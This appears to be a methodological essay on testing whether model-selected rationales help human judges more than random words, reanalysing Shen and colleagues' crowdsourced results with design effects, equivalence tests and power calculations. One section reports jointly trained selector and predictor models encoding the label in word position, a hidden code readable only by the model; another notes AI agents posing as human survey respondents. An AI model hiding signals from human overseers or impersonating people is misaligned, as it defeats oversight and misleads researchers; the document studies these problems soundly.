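Careless answers reduce the measured advantage of a rationale over random words. Someone who clicks without reading is right half the time in both conditions, so if a quarter of the answers come from such people, a true advantage of 10 points shrinks to 7.5. With enough careless answers, a useful rationale looks no better than random words.

The pay gave workers a reason to hurry. Shen and colleagues paid $0.20 for a task of five reviews, shown at five length levels that add up to one and a half full reviews. That is about 1,100 words if the reviews were of average length for the dataset. At a typical 240 words a minute, reading them takes around four and a half minutes, so the pay works out to less than $3 an hour. Hase and Bansal paid $15 an hour to undergraduates they tested in person, but could afford only 32.

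As a safeguard, Shen and colleagues admitted only workers who were in the United States, had at least 3,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 98%, and passed a qualification task. More recent evidence casts doubt on such filters. Kay (2025), in *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, gave workers pairs of contradictory statements, such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". Attentive people who agree with one should disagree with the other, but for over 96% of the pairs, workers who agreed with one statement tended to also agree with the other. Restricting the sample to workers with more than 500 completed tasks and an approval rate above 95% didn't solve the problem.

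Kay collected those answers in 2024, and they don't show that the judges in the earlier study were equally careless. The judges' scores suggest that at least some of them read the text, because accuracy with rationales rose well above chance as more words became visible. People who ignored the text would have done equally badly at every length. Some of the judges may still have been careless, which would make the measured advantages too small.

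Nobody can now repeat the study on the same platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on September 30, 2026 (Amazon, *Mechanical Turk is no longer available*). Experimenters who recruit elsewhere have to exclude AI agents that pose as people. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) tested seven sources of online participants in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. The share of respondents who failed at least one of five detection tests ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on Mechanical Turk, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person.

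Unlike a careless person, an AI agent is likely to classify film reviews well even from scattered words, and it may recognise some reviews from a public dataset. It would then score highly in both conditions, leaving little room for explanations to outperform random masking. The most effective detection test Zhang and colleagues found uses typing rhythm, keystrokes and pasting. Judges in the usual guessing test only click, so the experimenter would need to add a question that they answer by typing a sentence.

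### The results at every length

Shen and colleagues give overall accuracy as numbers only at the 10% level, where it was 61% for rationales and 63% for random words. They plot overall accuracy for the other lengths in a graph, but they publish recall for each label at every length. Recall for negative reviews is the share of guesses about negative reviews that were correct, and recall for positive reviews is defined the same way. The mean of the two equals overall accuracy if judges made equally many guesses about each kind. The table gives both recalls and their mean in percent, and the advantage over random words in percentage points.

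| Length level | Rationale: negative / positive | Mean | Random: negative / positive | Mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 / 58 | 57 | 57 / 70 | 63.5 | −6.5 |
| 20% | 61 / 77 | 69 | 60 / 74 | 67 | 2 |
| 30% | 76 / 78 | 77 | 61 / 78 | 69.5 | 7.5 |
| 40% | 76 / 85 | 80.5 | 63 / 79 | 71 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 78 / 84 | 81 | 63 / 84 | 73.5 | 7.5 |

At 10%, the published numbers are inconsistent. Overall accuracy is an average of the two recalls, weighted by the number of guesses about each kind of review, so it has to lie between them. The reported 63% for random words does, but the 61% for rationales is higher than both of their recalls, 56% and 58%. Shen and colleagues may have averaged the answers differently or treated the "empty" ones differently in the two calculations. Either way, the rationales did no better than random words, but they could have been two points worse or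 more than six.

The scores for random words rise at every step, from 63.5% to 73.5%, although Shen and colleagues write that the random condition shows no apparent trend. The rationale condition rises faster, gaining 24 points over the same range, but an experimenter who assumed a flat random score would overestimate its advantage at longer lengths. The 50% rationales score 17.5 points higher than a random tenth of the review, but only 7.5 points higher than a random half.

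The results also differed between negative and positive reviews. At 30% and 50%, rationales led random words by 15 points on negative reviews but scored the same on positive ones. With random words, judges recognised only 63% of negative reviews even when half the text was visible. This may be because reviewers who dislike a film still describe its plot and praise some of its actors, so a random selection of words sounds kinder than the verdict. At 10%, the rationales' deficit came almost entirely from positive reviews, where random words led by 12 points.

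Shen and colleagues concluded that the shortest rationales are not the best for people, contrary to a common assumption. Earlier studies of the same dataset had mostly extracted 10% to 30% of the text. Shen and colleagues also suggested that the information readers need starts to level off at around 40%. The scores with rationales fit this, rising by 12 points from 10% to 20% but by only half a point from 40% to 50%.

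The levelling off may reflect LimitedInk's selections, though, rather than what readers need. The study had no full-text condition to show how well these judges could have done. In the study by Jain and colleagues, majorities of three judges reached 99% accuracy with human-marked passages that covered under a third of the text on average. Taking a majority would raise accuracy to only about 91% for three independent judges who were each right 81% of the time. A better selection could probably have made readers more accurate with fewer words.

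Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only film reviews and only rationales from LimitedInk. A different model might choose a more useful 10% of the text. In shorter texts, random words are less likely to include an informative one, so even a mediocre selection might beat the control.

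## Testing the difference

Shen and colleagues report that at the 10% level, judges were right 61% of the time with rationales and 63% with random words. Another sample of judges would have given slightly different figures, so the experimenter has to estimate how much of the two-point gap could be due to chance. This means testing the advantage over random at a single length level.

### An interval around the 10% result

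Each completed task included one review at the 10% level, so the 1,169 tasks produced 1,169 answers there, or about 585 per condition if judges completed equally many tasks of each kind. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{585} + \frac{0.63 \times 0.37}{585}} \approx 0.028.$$

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed difference, here from −7.6 to +3.6 percentage points. If someone repeated the study many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true difference.

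The interval contains zero, so these figures don't show that the rationales were worse than random words. They are stronger evidence against the claim that the rationales were clearly better, because an advantage of five points or more lies outside the interval. But the calculation assumes that the published percentages are accurate and that each answer is independent of the others, and both assumptions are doubtful.

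### The published significance test

Shen and colleagues report a significant difference at this length, with t = 2.27 and p = 0.02. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two conditions were really the same. The test compares average answers rather than accuracy, which is why its result seems to contradict the interval. Shen and colleagues coded each "positive" answer as 1 and each "negative" answer as 2, and the average was 1.24 for rationales and 1.32 for random words.

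The average code reflects which labels judges chose, not whether those labels were correct. Suppose half the reviews are negative, and one group of judges labels every review correctly while another labels every review incorrectly. Both groups average 1.5, so the test finds no difference between them.

The published standard deviations show a second problem. If every answer is 1 or 2 and the average is 1.24, then 24% of the answers are 2, and the standard deviation has to be $\sqrt{0.24 \times 0.76} \approx 0.43$, but the published figure is 0.71. For random words, the formula gives 0.47 and the published figure is 0.54. So some answers must have been coded as something other than 1 or 2. They were probably the third option on the task page, "It's an Empty Input", coded as 0.

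### How many judges answered "empty"

Shen and colleagues don't report how often judges chose this option, but two separate calculations from their published figures give nearly the same estimate.

The first uses the averages and standard deviations. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of answers coded 0, 1 and 2, $M$ the average and $S$ the standard deviation. Then

$$p_0 + p_1 + p_2 = 1, \qquad p_1 + 2p_2 = M, \qquad p_1 + 4p_2 = S^2 + M^2.$$

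For rationales, $S^2 + M^2 = 0.50 + 1.54 = 2.04$. Subtracting the second equation from the third gives $2p_2 = 2.04 - 1.24 = 0.80$, so 40% of the answers were "negative". The second equation then gives 44% "positive", which leaves 16% "empty". For random words, the same steps give 36% "negative", 61% "positive" and 4% "empty" (the shares add up to 101% because of rounding).

The second calculation uses precision and recall, and doesn't depend on how anyone coded the answers. Precision for negative reviews is the share of "negative" answers that were right. Suppose there were 100 answers about negative reviews and 100 about positive ones. With rationales, recall for negative reviews was 56%, so 56 answers were correctly "negative". Precision was 66%, so there were 56 / 0.66 ≈ 85 "negative" answers in total. For positive reviews, recall was 58% and precision 70%, which gives 58 / 0.70 ≈ 83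 "positive" answers. Together these make 168 answers, so the other 32 of the 200, or 16%, were neither "negative" nor "positive". For random words, the totals are 57 / 0.67 ≈ 85 and 70 / 0.66 ≈ 106, which leaves 9 answers out of 200, or 4%.

At the other lengths, this second calculation gives about 5% "empty" answers for the 20% rationales and less than 1% for longer ones, while the share for random words stays between zero and about 4% throughout. Judges therefore seem to have used the "empty" option heavily only for the shortest rationales.

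The two calculations differ in one detail, the share of "negative" answers for random words, which is 36% in the first and 43% in the second. They would match if only about 43% of the answers in that condition had been about negative reviews, instead of the half assumed in the second calculation. This would barely change the estimated share of "empty" answers.

The "empty" answers, which were coded as zero, also explain why the published test was significant. Among the answers that named a label, about 48% were "negative" with rationales and 37% with random words, so the averages without the zeros would be about 1.48 and 1.37. The published averages are in the opposite order because the rationale condition had more zeros, which lowered its average. The p-value of 0.02 is therefore not evidence that judges were less accurate with the rationales.

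### What the "empty" answers do to accuracy

An analyst can count "empty" answers as wrong, treat them as coin flips or drop them. The table shows how each choice affects the comparison at 10%. The last three rows are estimates from the published precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of answers about positive and negative reviews. All figures are percentages or percentage points, and the intervals still treat the answers as independent.

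| "Empty" answers | Rationale | Random | Advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published, treatment unstated | 61 | 63 | −2 | −7.6 to +3.6 |
| Counted as wrong | 57 | 63.5 | −6.5 | −12.1 to −0.9 |
| Treated as coin flips | 65.1 | 65.7 | −0.6 | −6.1 to +4.8 |
| Dropped | 68.0 | 66.4 | +1.5 | −4.2 to +7.2 |

The result ranges from a significant disadvantage to a slight advantage, depending on how the experimenter treats the "empty" answers, which make up 16% of one condition and 4% of the other. Treating them as coin flips comes closest to the forced choice that would have avoided the problem, and it makes the two conditions practically equal. Dropping them favours the rationales if judges answered "empty" when a text was hard, but is correct if the page displayed nothing because of a software fault.

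The recalls imply an accuracy of about 57% for the rationales, but the published figure is 61%. This discrepancy also affects the comparison with random words. If 61% is correct and "empty" answers were counted as wrong, then judges who chose a label were right about 73% of the time with rationales and 66% with random words, a seven-point advantage for the rationales.

The individual answers are needed to tell which of these readings is correct. The first place to look for them is the code repository linked in the paper. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) recommend sharing anonymised raw data from human evaluations together with the analysis code. A file with five columns (judge, review, condition, length and answer) would be enough here.

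### Answers that resemble each other

The intervals so far treat the 585 answers as independent, but about 110 judges gave all 1,169 answers at the 10% level, an average of 10.6 each. Some judges read more carefully than others and tend to be right more often, so a judge's tenth answer adds less information than an answer from a new judge. Ignoring this clustering makes confidence intervals too narrow and p-values too small, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains for patients who share a medical practice.

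The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the number of answers needed for a given precision. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives it as

$$DE = 1 + \rho\,(m - 1),$$

where $m$ is the number of answers per judge and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers by the same judge. If $\rho$ is 0, clustering makes no difference. If it is 1, each judge counts as a single answer. Shen and colleagues don't report $\rho$, but 0.05 is a reasonable guess. At an average accuracy of 62%, it means that judges' individual accuracies have a standard deviation of about 11 points. The design effect is then

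$$1 + 0.05 \times (10.6 - 1) = 1.48,$$

so the 585 answers in each condition are worth about 395 independent ones. The standard error grows by the square root of 1.48, from 2.8 to 3.5 points, and the interval for the published result widens to between −8.8 and +4.8 points. The same correction applied to the row that counts "empty" answers as wrong gives −13.3 to +0.3, so that disadvantage is no longer significant.

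Some judges probably completed many more tasks than others, which increases the design effect. The plan for a stroke study, *The ThRombolysis in UnconTrolled Hypertension (TRUTH) protocol*, uses a version by Kerry and Bland for unequal clusters:

$$DE = 1 + \rho\,\big[(cv^2 + 1)\,m - 1\big].$$

Here $m$ is the average number of answers per judge and $cv$ is the standard deviation of that number divided by $m$. If the standard deviation was six tasks, the design effect is 1.65. A cautious analyst can instead use the largest possible cluster, which is 20 tasks because each judge could complete at most one per batch. That gives a design effect of 1.95 and an interval from −9.8 to +5.8, which no longer excludes a five-point advantage.

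Answers about the same text also resemble each other, because some reviews are easy to classify from almost any few words. This does little harm to the comparison, because both conditions used the same reviews and an easy review raises both scores. Shared masks are a bigger problem, because about six judges saw each one, and a mask that happens to show or hide the telling words makes most of them right or wrong together.

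Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, measured how often this kind of dependence leads to false positives. They collected ratings of computer-written summaries, estimated how much the raters and documents varied, and simulated studies in which all the systems were equally good. Each simulated study had 100 documents and three ratings per summary. A standard test with a 5% threshold should give a false positive in 5% of such studies. The rate was about 40% when the same three people rated everything, and it was still about three percentage points too high with 60 raters.

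### A model with judges and texts

A mixed-effects model deals with judges and texts together. It estimates the average effect of the condition while allowing each judge and each text to differ from the average. For right-or-wrong answers, the model can be

$$\log\frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 r_{ij} + u_j + v_i + w_i r_{ij}.$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that judge $j$ is right about text $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is 1 if the judge sees the rationale and 0 if the judge sees random words. The left side is the log-odds, which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

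- $\beta_0$, the log-odds of a right answer with random words for an average judge and text
- $\beta_1$, the effect of showing the rationale instead, which is the quantity to test
- $u_j$, how much better or worse than average judge $j$ is
- $v_i$, how easy text $i$ is with random words
- $w_i$, how much more or less than average the rationale helps on text $i$

The software treats the $u$, $v$ and $w$ terms as random draws from bell curves centred on zero and estimates how widely each varies. $\beta_1$ is easier to understand when converted to percentages. For an average judge and text, a $\beta_1$ of 0.22 would raise accuracy from 63% to 68%.

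The term $w_i$ accounts for lucky and unlucky masks. Leaving it out amounts to assuming that the rationale helps equally on every text, and usually makes the interval for $\beta_1$ too narrow. Steen and Markert include such a term for both documents and raters. In the study by Shen and colleagues, each judge saw only one condition, so the data can't show whether the rationales helped some judges more than others. If each judge worked in both conditions, the model could include a corresponding term for judges.

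Steen and Markert also suggest a simpler method, which averages the answers within independent blocks and compares the averages with an ordinary test. The blocks are independent only if no judge works on more than one block of texts. The judges in this study could work on all 20 batches, so a mixed-effects model is the better choice.

### Finding no difference and showing there is none

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the rationale is useless. After correction for clustering, the interval for the published 10% result includes no difference, a four-point advantage and an eight-point disadvantage. A study with only 20 answers would usually miss even a 20-point advantage.

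An equivalence test can show that a difference is too small to matter, though no statistical test can show that it is exactly zero. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the standard procedure, two one-sided tests. The experimenter first chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, say five points in either direction. One test tries to reject the hypothesis that the rationale is better by five points or more, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it is worse by five points or more. If both succeed at the 5% level, the experimenter can treat the two conditions as equivalent. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves out 5% at one end.

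Combining this with the ordinary test gives four possible outcomes. The examples use a five-point margin.

| Outcome | Example of an interval | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Different, not equivalent | +3 to +11 | The rationale helps, perhaps by enough to matter |
| Equivalent, not different | −3 to +2 | Any difference is too small to matter |
| Different and equivalent | +1 to +4 | The rationale helps, but too little to matter |
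| Undetermined | −8 to +4 | The study was too small to decide |

With the clustering correction (1.48), the 90% interval for the published 10% result runs from −7.7 to +3.7 points. It includes zero and extends below −5, so the outcome is undetermined. Shen and colleagues' figures therefore don't establish that the shortest rationales are equivalent to random words.

Often only one of the two tests matters. Someone deciding whether to show short rationales to readers needs to know whether they are usefully better than random words, and doesn't need to distinguish "equal" from "worse". The upper test is enough for that decision, and on the published figures it rejects an advantage of five points or more (p = 0.02). This result can also change with the treatment of "empty" answers. Counting them as coin flips puts the upper end of the interval at +4.9, just below five points, but dropping them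 raises it to about +7, so a five-point advantage can no longer be rejected.

### Choosing the margin

The experimenter should base the margin on the purpose of the rationale and has to fix it before seeing the data. Otherwise, they can always find a margin that makes the result look conclusive. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from medicine. On a 100-millimetre pain scale, patients with back pain begin to say that they feel slightly better when their rating improves by about 9 millimetres. Patients don't notice the effect of a treatment that improves their rating by less.

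The equivalent for a guessing test is the number of errors the rationale would have to prevent to justify using it. If people sort 1,000 reviews by reading extracts, an advantage of five percentage points prevents 50 mistakes. Whether that justifies running a rationale model depends on how serious a mistake is. Another guide is how much of the accuracy gap between random words and the full text the rationale should close.

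A replication can take its margin from the original study. *Equivalence Tests* and *Effects of tDCS on the attentional blink revisited*, which re-examines a brain-stimulation experiment, both use the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. If the new data reject an effect that large, the original study was too small to give convincing evidence of any effect that remains possible. For the comparison at 10%, with the clustering correction, this margin is about 5.2 points. The replicator can't choose it to suit the result, but it isn't based on what is useful to readers.

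### How many answers to collect

Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two conditions with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent answers needed in each is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_a + z_b)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{d^2},$$

where $d$ is the difference to detect or rule out. The values $z_a$ and $z_b$ depend on the significance threshold and the power. To detect a difference with a two-sided 5% test and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84. For equivalence they are 1.645 and 1.28, because both one-sided tests have to succeed. If random words score 63% and the true advantage is five points, then

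$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times (0.233 + 0.218)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}400.$$

The table gives the number of answers needed per condition for four aims, with 80% power and assuming a random-word score of 63%. The last two rows also assume that the true difference is zero.

| Aim | Independent answers | With design effect 1.48 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect an advantage of 10 points | 340 | 500 |
| Detect an advantage of 5 points | 1,400 | 2,100 |
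| Rule out an advantage of 5 points or more | 1,150 | 1,700 |
| Show equivalence within 5 points | 1,600 | 2,400 |

Shen and colleagues had 585 answers per condition at each length, enough to detect an advantage of about 10 points after allowing for clustering. If the true advantage were five points, their study would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting it. Any significant result would then have overestimated the advantage, because with so few answers an observed difference has to reach about 6.6 points to be significant.

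Collecting more answers from the same people would help only up to a point. As the number of answers per judge grows, the equivalent number of independent answers approaches the number of judges divided by $\rho$. For 55 judges and a correlation of 0.05, that limit is 1,100, which is below the 1,400 independent answers needed to detect five points. About 200 judges per condition would be enough, with the same 10.6 answers each. Using more texts also helps. Steen and Markert found that, for a fixed number of ratings, giving each rater a separate set of documents produced more power than having several raters judge the same ones.

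The formula and the design effect are approximations, and they don't fully account for differences between masks. Card and colleagues recommend a simulation instead. For a guessing test, it has four steps:

1. Assume an advantage, such as five points, and amounts of variation between judges and between texts, taken from a pilot study or earlier data.
2. Generate artificial answers for the planned number of judges and texts.
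3. Analyse them with the test planned for the real data, such as the mixed-effects model.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and count how often the test finds a significant difference in the right direction.

That share is the power. Since the assumptions in the first step are uncertain, the experimenter should try a range of values, and should do so before the study. Card and colleagues warn against calculating power afterwards from the observed difference. Doing so would be pointless here because a study that observed a difference of two points will always appear to have had little power to detect it.

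Few researchers do any of this. Card and colleagues examined 41 papers from a 2019 conference that compared systems using human ratings. In 69% of the experiments, people rated 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three. With typical variation between raters, a study of that size has adequate power to detect only differences of about a fifth of the rating scale or more. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to evaluate long computer-written texts, and describes power analyses and reports of statistical confidence as exceedingly rare.

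A study with five length levels also offers five chances to find a difference. If the rationale were no better than random words at any length, five independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result 23% of the time. The experimenter can name one length in advance as the main comparison, or require p < 0.01 at each of the five. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines for AI evaluations, recommends that researchers report how they handled multiple comparisons, which analyses they planned beforehand, the smallest effect the study could detect, and which answers they assumed were independent. The plan for a random-mask study should also state how the analysis will handle answers that choose neither label.

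## Interpreting a result of no advantage

Suppose judges guessed the label about as well from random words as from the rationale, the study was large enough to rule out a useful advantage, and "empty" answers can't explain the result. The experimenter can then conclude only that the selected words helped these readers guess the label no more than the same number of random words did, on this task and at this length and in this display.

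A rationale can still be informative when it shows no advantage over randomly masked text. In the study by Shen and colleagues, judges did clearly better than chance with the shortest rationales, but they did about as well with random words.

### A code that only the model can read

A rationale can contain everything a model needs to predict the label and still be useless to a person. Training a selector and a predictor together rewards them for correct labels and short selections, and they can achieve both by using the selection as a code for the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) gives an example in which the selector works out the label from the full text, then shows only the first word for one class and only the last word for the other. The predictor can then get the label right every time from the position of the visible word.

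Suppose the first word stands for "negative". The rationale for the invented review of the film with the lovely songs is then "The". A judge who sees only this word has to guess and is right 50% of the time. The word-counting judge would be right 55% of the time with one random word from the same review. Comparison with the random-mask control would therefore show a small disadvantage for a rationale from which the model predicts the label perfectly.

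Trained models can learn such codes. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* applied the 2016 method of Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola to short passages about the appearance of beers, with a penalty for selecting more than 20% of the words or more than three fragments. The selector tended to pick colour words such as "yellow" and "dark-brown". Most of these passages begin by describing the colour, so a selector could use some colours to signal a positive label and others a negative one. This evidence is only suggestive, because drinkers may prefer some colours.

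The same paper has stronger evidence from a different selector, which first classifies the passage and then chooses about eight words in four fragments. A predictor that saw only those words was right 87.0% of the time, almost the same as with the full passage (87.1%). But a separate classifier that saw only the *unselected* words reached 85.8%. When about eight random words were hidden instead, accuracy on the remaining words was 83.1%. So although the selected words were almost enough for the predictor, the selector had left behind more of the ordinary evidence than a random selection would have. Adding a training penalty for leaving useful words behind cut accuracy on the unselected words from 85.8% to 73.6%, while the predictor's accuracy fell only to 85.3%.

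### Information relative to a reader

Ordinary information theory measures how much a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a message. By that measure, the single word in the code above is as informative about the label as the whole review. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure that depends on who is reading. One of its examples is an encrypted text. It contains as much information as the plain text in the ordinary sense, because a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but a person can't predict anything from it.

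Let $Y$ be the label, $X$ the visible words, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of prediction rules that a particular reader can use. A rule $f$ turns the visible words into a probability for each label. The reader's remaining uncertainty is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\big],$$

which is the average surprise at the true label under the best rule in the set. (The symbol "inf" stands for the lowest value the rules can reach or approach.) Usable information is the amount by which the words reduce this uncertainty,

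$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees no words.

If both labels are equally common, a reader who sees nothing can do no better than give each a probability of 50%, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. The predictor's rules include "first word means negative, last word means positive", which always gives the true label a probability of 1. This removes all the uncertainty, so the rationale carries the maximum of 1 bit for the predictor. If the meaning of the visible word is unrelated to the verdict, a judge who uses only that meaning stays at 50%, and the same rationale carries 0 bits for that judge.

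Explaining the code to the judge would add a rule to the set and raise the usable information to 1 bit, as long as the display shows where the word came from. The random-length ellipses that Shen and colleagues used would hide this, so even a judge who knew the code would have trouble reading it.

Similarly, *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network's internal representation can have high total information about a label but low usable information, because it encodes the label in a form too complicated for a simpler program to read.

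In terms of usable information, a null result means that the two selections give one kind of reader about the same amount. At the 10% length level, both amounts were small. If the labels are equally common and both kinds of error are equally likely, 61% accuracy corresponds to about 0.04 bits and 63% to about 0.05 bits.

The definition assumes that readers use the best rule available to them and can ignore words that don't help, so usable information is never negative, but real judges can be misled. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for single examples, which is negative when a model would have predicted better by ignoring the input. By analogy, a judge who gives the true label 50% without any text and 20% after reading a misleading rationale has lost 1.3 bits. The average advantage can therefore be zero even when the rationale helped a lot on some reviews,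 because it misled people on others. To check for this, an experimenter needs results for individual reviews, with several random masks for each.

### Cues that people don't recognise

A rationale can also be faithful and still mean nothing to people, as the names "quentin" and "clint" probably did in Nguyen's study. A null result then shows only that people don't use the same cues as the model.

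Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, came close to testing this with people. They repeatedly removed the least important word from a model's input for as long as its prediction stayed the same, which often left only one or two words. Given a passage about Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was reduced to "did".

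The experiments covered three tasks: answering questions about a passage (SQuAD) or an image (VQA), and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI). Feng and colleagues shortened only the question or, in SNLI, the second sentence. They took 200 correctly classified examples per task and gave one group of crowd workers the original inputs and another group the shortened ones. They also showed workers each original next to two shortened versions, one from the procedure and one with words removed at random to the same length, and asked which they preferred.

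They then retrained the models to be uncertain about the shortened inputs and repeated the experiments. The table gives workers' accuracy and how often they preferred the procedure's version to the random one. All figures are percentages except accuracy on SQuAD, which is an F1 score measuring overlap with the correct answer.

| Task | Accuracy: original | Accuracy: shortened | Accuracy: shortened, after retraining | Preferred to random | Preferred to random, after retraining |
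|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.6 | 31.7 | 51.6 | 53.7 | 62.8 |
| SNLI, follows | 76.4 | 27.7 | 32.4 | 42.3 | 50.6 |
| SNLI, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 58.9 |
| SNLI, contradicts | 76.2 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 49.9 | 56.9 |
| VQA | 76.1 | 40.6 | 51.9 | 61.6 | 61.9 |

Before retraining, workers' choices on SQuAD and SNLI were split almost evenly. Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortened inputs appeared almost random to people. That conclusion fits VQA less well, because 200 independent random choices would be unlikely to produce a 61.6% share.

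Workers in this preference test didn't guess a label from the random versions, so the test can't measure an advantage over random. It does show that a model can keep its prediction from only words that look arbitrary to people.

Those words may not have been the reason for the original prediction. If the model would give the same answer to almost any remnant of the question, then "did" doesn't explain that answer. Feng and colleagues compare the remnants to adversarial examples, inputs that exploit a model's weaknesses, more than to explanations. However, some remnants probably contain real cues. When Feng and colleagues gave a different SNLI model 50 shortened inputs from each of the three classes, it made the same prediction as the first model 81.3% of the time, compared with a third for a model that always predicted the same class.

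The retraining results show that a result of no advantage can be due to the model rather than the explanation method. The procedure for removing words was the same before and after retraining, and the models' accuracy on normal inputs hardly changed, but people's preference for the versions shortened by the procedure over the random ones rose on SQuAD and in all three SNLI classes. People's higher accuracy with shortened inputs is weaker evidence of improvement, because those inputs also kept more words after retraining (an average of 5.0 instead of 2.3 for SQuAD questions). The preference test doesn't have this problem, because the random versions were shortened to the new lengths.

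Image classifiers behave similarly. *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, 2020) reports models that made confident predictions with 95% of an image masked, when people could see nothing meaningful in the remaining pixels. Those pixels still formed statistical patterns that were valid across the benchmark and sufficient for high test accuracy.

These models are old and small by today's standards, but newer work also distinguishes faithful explanations from those people would choose. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) masked words and measured how much this changed a language model's probability for the correct answer relative to the alternative. By this measure, the words that models picked as their own reasons were overall at least as faithful as those that human annotators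 picked.

Human performance is also a coarse measure of faithfulness. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 200 people predict an AI's decisions about artificial time series, about which they had no prior knowledge. The explanations were 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. People did worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but not at 85%. Two explanations can therefore differ in faithfulness without measurably affecting how well people predict the model.

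### Other lengths, larger fragments and more context

Finding no advantage at one rationale length is weak evidence about other lengths. The rationales of Shen and colleagues did no better than random words at 10% of the text but did better from 30% upwards, so their method could select useful words once it was allowed enough of them.

The type of fragment can matter as much. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested explanations of three language models that answered questions about short passages. A judge saw a question, the model's answer and an explanation of that answer, then predicted how the model would answer a second question about the same passage. The explanations quoted either the sentence or the word that MExGen, an attribution method, ranked highest.

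Hong and Roth also tested randomly selected sentences and words for one of the models, Llama-3-8B. The highest-ranked sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 16.9 percentage points compared with no explanation, and a random sentence raised it by 4.5. Single words helped little however they were chosen, and the highest-ranked word lowered the judge's score by 0.3 points. An experimenter who tested only words would have found no useful advantage and might have rejected an attribution method that clearly beat random selection with sentences.

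This result has two weaknesses as evidence about human readers. The judge was a language model, GPT-5-mini. The comparison also matched the number of sentences but not the number of words, so if the highest-ranked sentences tended to be longer, their length could explain part of the lead.

There seem to be no human studies from 2025 or 2026 that compare rationales with random extracts of the same length, so the human results are mostly for small, older classifiers. In Hong and Roth's experiment, as in the human studies, the selection of text helped in some formats and not in others, but the experiment can't show whether people would respond as GPT-5-mini did.

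Finding no advantage when the rest of the text is hidden also doesn't show that the words would be useless as highlights in a text readers can see. A reader who sees "flat" highlighted can read the sentence around it and learn whether the jokes were flat or only the landscape. In Nguyen's study, workers who could read the whole review guessed the classifier's output much better with explanation highlights than with random ones.

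### Texts in which almost any words will do

Sometimes a good selection shows no advantage because random words also reveal the verdict. In a 20-sentence review where the verdict is clear from any of 10 sentences and absent from the rest, three random sentences include at least one clear verdict 89% of the time. A judge who is right after seeing a verdict and otherwise flips a coin would score about 95%, so even a perfect selection could lead by only five points. With more repetition or more visible sentences, the possible lead soon becomes too small to measure.

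*Look Closer* (2026) provides an example in which the judge is a machine that detects AI-generated images. Each image is divided into sixteen patches, and the detector is given only one. It was right 98.78% of the time with a random patch, compared with 99.01% with the whole image. A selection method could hardly have improved on the random patch, because traces of the image generator were present nearly everywhere. Choosing the patch with the most complex texture lowered accuracy to 94.91%.

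Useful material in the comparison group can hide a difference in other designs as well. *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length* (2026) tested whether programs that shorten texts tend to select the sentences that readers highlight. The study labelled the 2,101 most-marked sentences as highlights and compared them with the rest. But about 30% of the sentences in the comparison group also had marks from at least two readers, which shrank every difference towards zero. The study first concluded that no unsupervised program matched readers' choices beyond what superficial features such as length and position would predict, but later revised this because a language model did.

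When the random selection in the guessing test includes informative words, the result correctly shows that readers could do without the rationale. But testing whether a method can recognise informative words requires texts in which such words are rarer.

### Nine methods on three tasks

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni provide the clearest evidence that the result depends on the task. They compared nine ways of choosing fragments to explain a small neural network, and two of the nine were random. The texts were positive and negative Amazon product reviews, and abstracts of arXiv papers in computer science, mathematics and physics.

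Each combination of task and dataset used 100 texts. Three crowd workers answered each question about the reviews. The abstracts required more knowledge, so one person with a background in computer science, mathematics, physics or engineering answered each question about them.

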